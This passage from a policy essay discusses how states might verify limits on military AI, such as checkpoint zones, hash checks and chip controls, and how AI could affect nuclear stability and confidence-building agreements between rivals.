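
A state also has a strong reason to refuse to share a recognizer's weights. Lamberth and Scharre quote the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who observe that the openness needed to prove compliance can also expose weaknesses to an enemy. A rival could use the same weights that would prove compliance to design patterns that hide its own launchers from the recognizer.

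### Ways to verify limits on military AI

Lamberth and Scharre think that a ban on all military AI would be unworkable but that states could limit some uses. One way is to regulate features that inspectors can see, such as a weapon's size, range or warhead. If states feared swarms of small autonomous drones, they could ban all small armed drones, including those that a person steers. Cold War treaties did something similar when they limited whole classes of missile instead of only those with nuclear warheads. But states would also have to give up weapons that worry nobody, which makes agreement less likely.

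States could also regulate how military AI systems behave, whatever algorithm they use. For example, they could require uncrewed warships to keep a certain distance from other ships or to give a clear warning before firing. Other navies could see whether a ship complied. But a software update could change the ship's behavior overnight, and outsiders could not observe AI inside a nuclear command center.

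Computer chips are easier to track than software. Developers train the largest models on thousands of specialized chips, and in October 2022 the United States restricted exports of such chips to China. These controls work best before training, because a finished model needs far less computing power to run and can leak, as Meta's LLaMA language model did. Training also takes less computing power over time. Lamberth and Scharre cite an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of image recognition halved every nine months from 2012 to 2021, a roughly 4,000-fold drop. Limits on large-scale computing would therefore do little to stop a state from training a target recognizer, which can be thousands of times smaller than a leading language model.

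On-site inspections would give the most direct view of the software, but they could expose secrets, and a state could install a different version once the inspectors had left. A device that monitored the software continuously might detect the change, but it could also cause a crisis, since a routine update on the eve of a conflict might look like a violation. States could instead build the permitted code into hardware that nobody can alter, but then they could not easily correct errors in it.

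Mittelsteadt asks the narrower question of whether inspectors can verify what an AI system can control. He proposes dividing a weapon such as a drone into two kinds of zone. "Quarantine zones" stay secret, and inspectors assume that they contain AI. "Verification zones" are open to inspection and include the part that releases weapons. A short piece of software between them, called a checkpoint, might accept target coordinates from an AI system but block any order to fire that did not come from a person. Inspectors would have to examine only the checkpoint and the verification zones.

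Existing weapons mostly lack such clean divisions, so states would have to redesign them. Mittelsteadt warns that the checkpoints could slow a weapon down and that more openness could make it easier to hack. Even a perfect inspection would show only that a person has to give the order, not whether that person examines each target or approves the software's suggestions in 20 seconds.

Inspectors could also check whether the part that releases weapons contains a specialized AI chip or is connected to one. This would reveal less about the design than reading the code would. But the check could miss AI running on an ordinary processor, which is usually slower but may be fast enough for a small drone.

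Mittelsteadt suggests detecting tampering after an inspection with a cryptographic hash, a calculation that turns a file of any length into a short string of characters. Changing one character of the file produces a completely different string, and nobody can work back from the string to the file. Inspectors could keep the string, repeat the calculation later and compare the results without holding the secret code.

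Mittelsteadt considers it extremely unlikely that a state could fake a match if inspectors used the best hash functions. A more practical problem is that a mismatch does not show what changed. If a military retrained its models every month, the hashes would change every month, and inspectors would have to return each time to check whether the new version broke the rules. Inspectors could also monitor the radiation a computer gives off as it runs, since unusual patterns might indicate altered code. Mittelsteadt presents these methods as starting points for engineers and accepts that a determined state could probably find ways around them.

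These methods test whether a state is respecting a limit. Most would reveal little about how well its software finds mobile launchers, which is what raised d in the invented case. A treaty might reassure a rival that a machine cannot fire by itself, but the rival could still fear a disarming strike.

### Horowitz's position in 2026

Horowitz argues in the 2026 article on strategic stability that the danger depends largely on second-strike capability, a state's ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. States that are more confident in this ability are less likely to use AI in ways that could cause escalation at machine speed. Senior American officials have shown little enthusiasm for AI in core nuclear tasks, perhaps because they trust their existing forces. Russia, which sees its conventional forces as weaker, has shown interest in uncrewed, nuclear-armed submarines and bombers. Horowitz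 thinks North Korea or even Pakistan might also be more tempted by automation.

The 2019 paper on nuclear stability had already made much the same prediction. Writing in 2026, Horowitz says more explicitly that nobody has the evidence to settle whether AI will make nuclear war more likely, and he lists arguments on each side.

| Use of AI | Why it may add to the danger | Why it may not |
|---|---|---|
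| Early warning | Developers have to train it on simulated attacks, enemies may deceive it, and staff who trust it may miss a false alarm | Militaries test critical systems strictly and want to keep control; faster detection could give leaders more time to think |
| Tracking launchers and submarines | States that fear losing these forces may feel pressure to strike first | An attacker would have to find them all and hit them before they moved |
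| Uncrewed nuclear bombers and submarines | Nobody on board can use judgment in a crisis | They could stay out for months, making retaliation more certain, and most states will not accept less control over them |
| Faster conventional war | Leaders who fear sudden defeat may adopt riskier launch policies | Nuclear war plans already allow for rapid defeat |

The doubts about tracking seem well founded. Horowitz and colleagues discuss a claim by the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press that satellites passing over roads every 24 minutes, together with drones and other sensors, could make mobile launchers vulnerable. A launcher driving at 40 kilometers an hour covers 16 kilometers between passes. At sea, small uncrewed vehicles have short-range sensors and limited batteries and cannot easily send data from underwater, so an attacker would need enormous numbers of them to follow submarines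 across an ocean.

A state may still fear a capability that its rival does not have, and Horowitz and colleagues accept that this fear could lead the state to raise alert levels or delegate launch authority. This complicates the 2026 position, which largely treats a state's confidence in its second strike as an influence on its choices about AI. A rival's AI can also reduce that confidence, and because the software is hidden, the state may be unable to find out whether its fear is justified.

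The claim that militaries test their systems strictly is less reassuring after the 2025 cuts to the Pentagon's operational testing office. However, those cuts do not show that nuclear systems get less testing, and the United States committed in 2022 to keeping a person in the loop for all actions critical to a president's decisions about nuclear use.

Horowitz adds that autocratic leaders may accept more risk because they often distrust their own officers, and automation would leave fewer people who could disobey a launch order. He expects the greatest danger when AI is good enough for states to want to deploy it but still has serious reliability problems. His model of trust also predicts too much confidence in AI at that stage.

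Poseidon, a nuclear-armed Russian torpedo, shows how an uncrewed weapon could make a war harder to end. Horowitz notes disagreement over whether it exists and how close it is to deployment. At its reported top speed of 70 knots, it would take more than two days to reach New York from the Barents Sea. If Russia could not recall it, the two governments might be negotiating a ceasefire while the torpedo was still travelling.

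### Confidence-building measures

Rivals can reduce the risk of an unwanted war without a treaty that limits weapons. They can use confidence-building measures, such as sharing information, giving notice of military movements and agreeing on rules of conduct. These measures depend on both sides wanting to avoid such a war.

The most widely supported measure for military AI is the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the US State Department published in February 2023. Sixty countries had endorsed it by the time of Horowitz's spring 2026 article. Horowitz credits it with starting to create shared norms. It is not legally binding and provides for no inspections, so a worried rival can verify little through it.

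Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that people should control nuclear weapons. Horowitz lists France, China, Britain and the United States, but not Russia, as having said they will not integrate AI into key decisions about these weapons. Horowitz expects the states least sure of their ability to retaliate to be the least willing to sign an agreement.

A ban on automatic retaliation would reduce the risk that a machine starts a nuclear war, but it could make a frightened government quicker to start one itself. The Soviet Union developed a partly automated system called Perimeter to help ensure retaliation if an attack killed its leaders. The CNAS report points out that leaders who trust such a system may feel less pressure to launch on a doubtful warning.

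Horowitz and Scharre also consider sharing test procedures and marking autonomous weapons with lights, paint or radio signals. Better testing could prevent accidents on both sides, but it would also help an enemy field more effective weapons. Markings would help only if states had good reasons to use them honestly, and a rival that misunderstood a marking might be worse off than if there were none.

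Their most developed proposal is an agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems. It would follow the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, in which the United States and the Soviet Union restricted dangerous maneuvers by their ships and arranged regular consultations. A new version could provide a hotline and require states to announce when they send autonomous craft into disputed areas. It could also set rules for how the craft behave near foreign forces, possibly including a rule that an autonomous ship never fires first, and rivals could watch for violations without seeing any code.

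Earlier agreements suggest that the benefits would be real but limited. Horowitz judges that the 1972 agreement reduced the risk of accidental conflict only mildly. American and Chinese ships and aircraft still had dangerous encounters after agreements in 1998 and 2014. When China and India fought on their border in 2020, their troops generally avoided firearms, as agreements from 1996 and 2005 required. This restraint probably saved lives.

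An agreement would also have to address how hard it is to prove that an incident was accidental. If the patrol boat's owner blamed a software fault, the best evidence would be the model and its records, which the owner would want to keep secret. A history of notifications and consultations might make the owner's explanation more believable. In spring 2026, Horowitz still described the agreement as a proposal that could build on existing US-China talks about incidents at sea.
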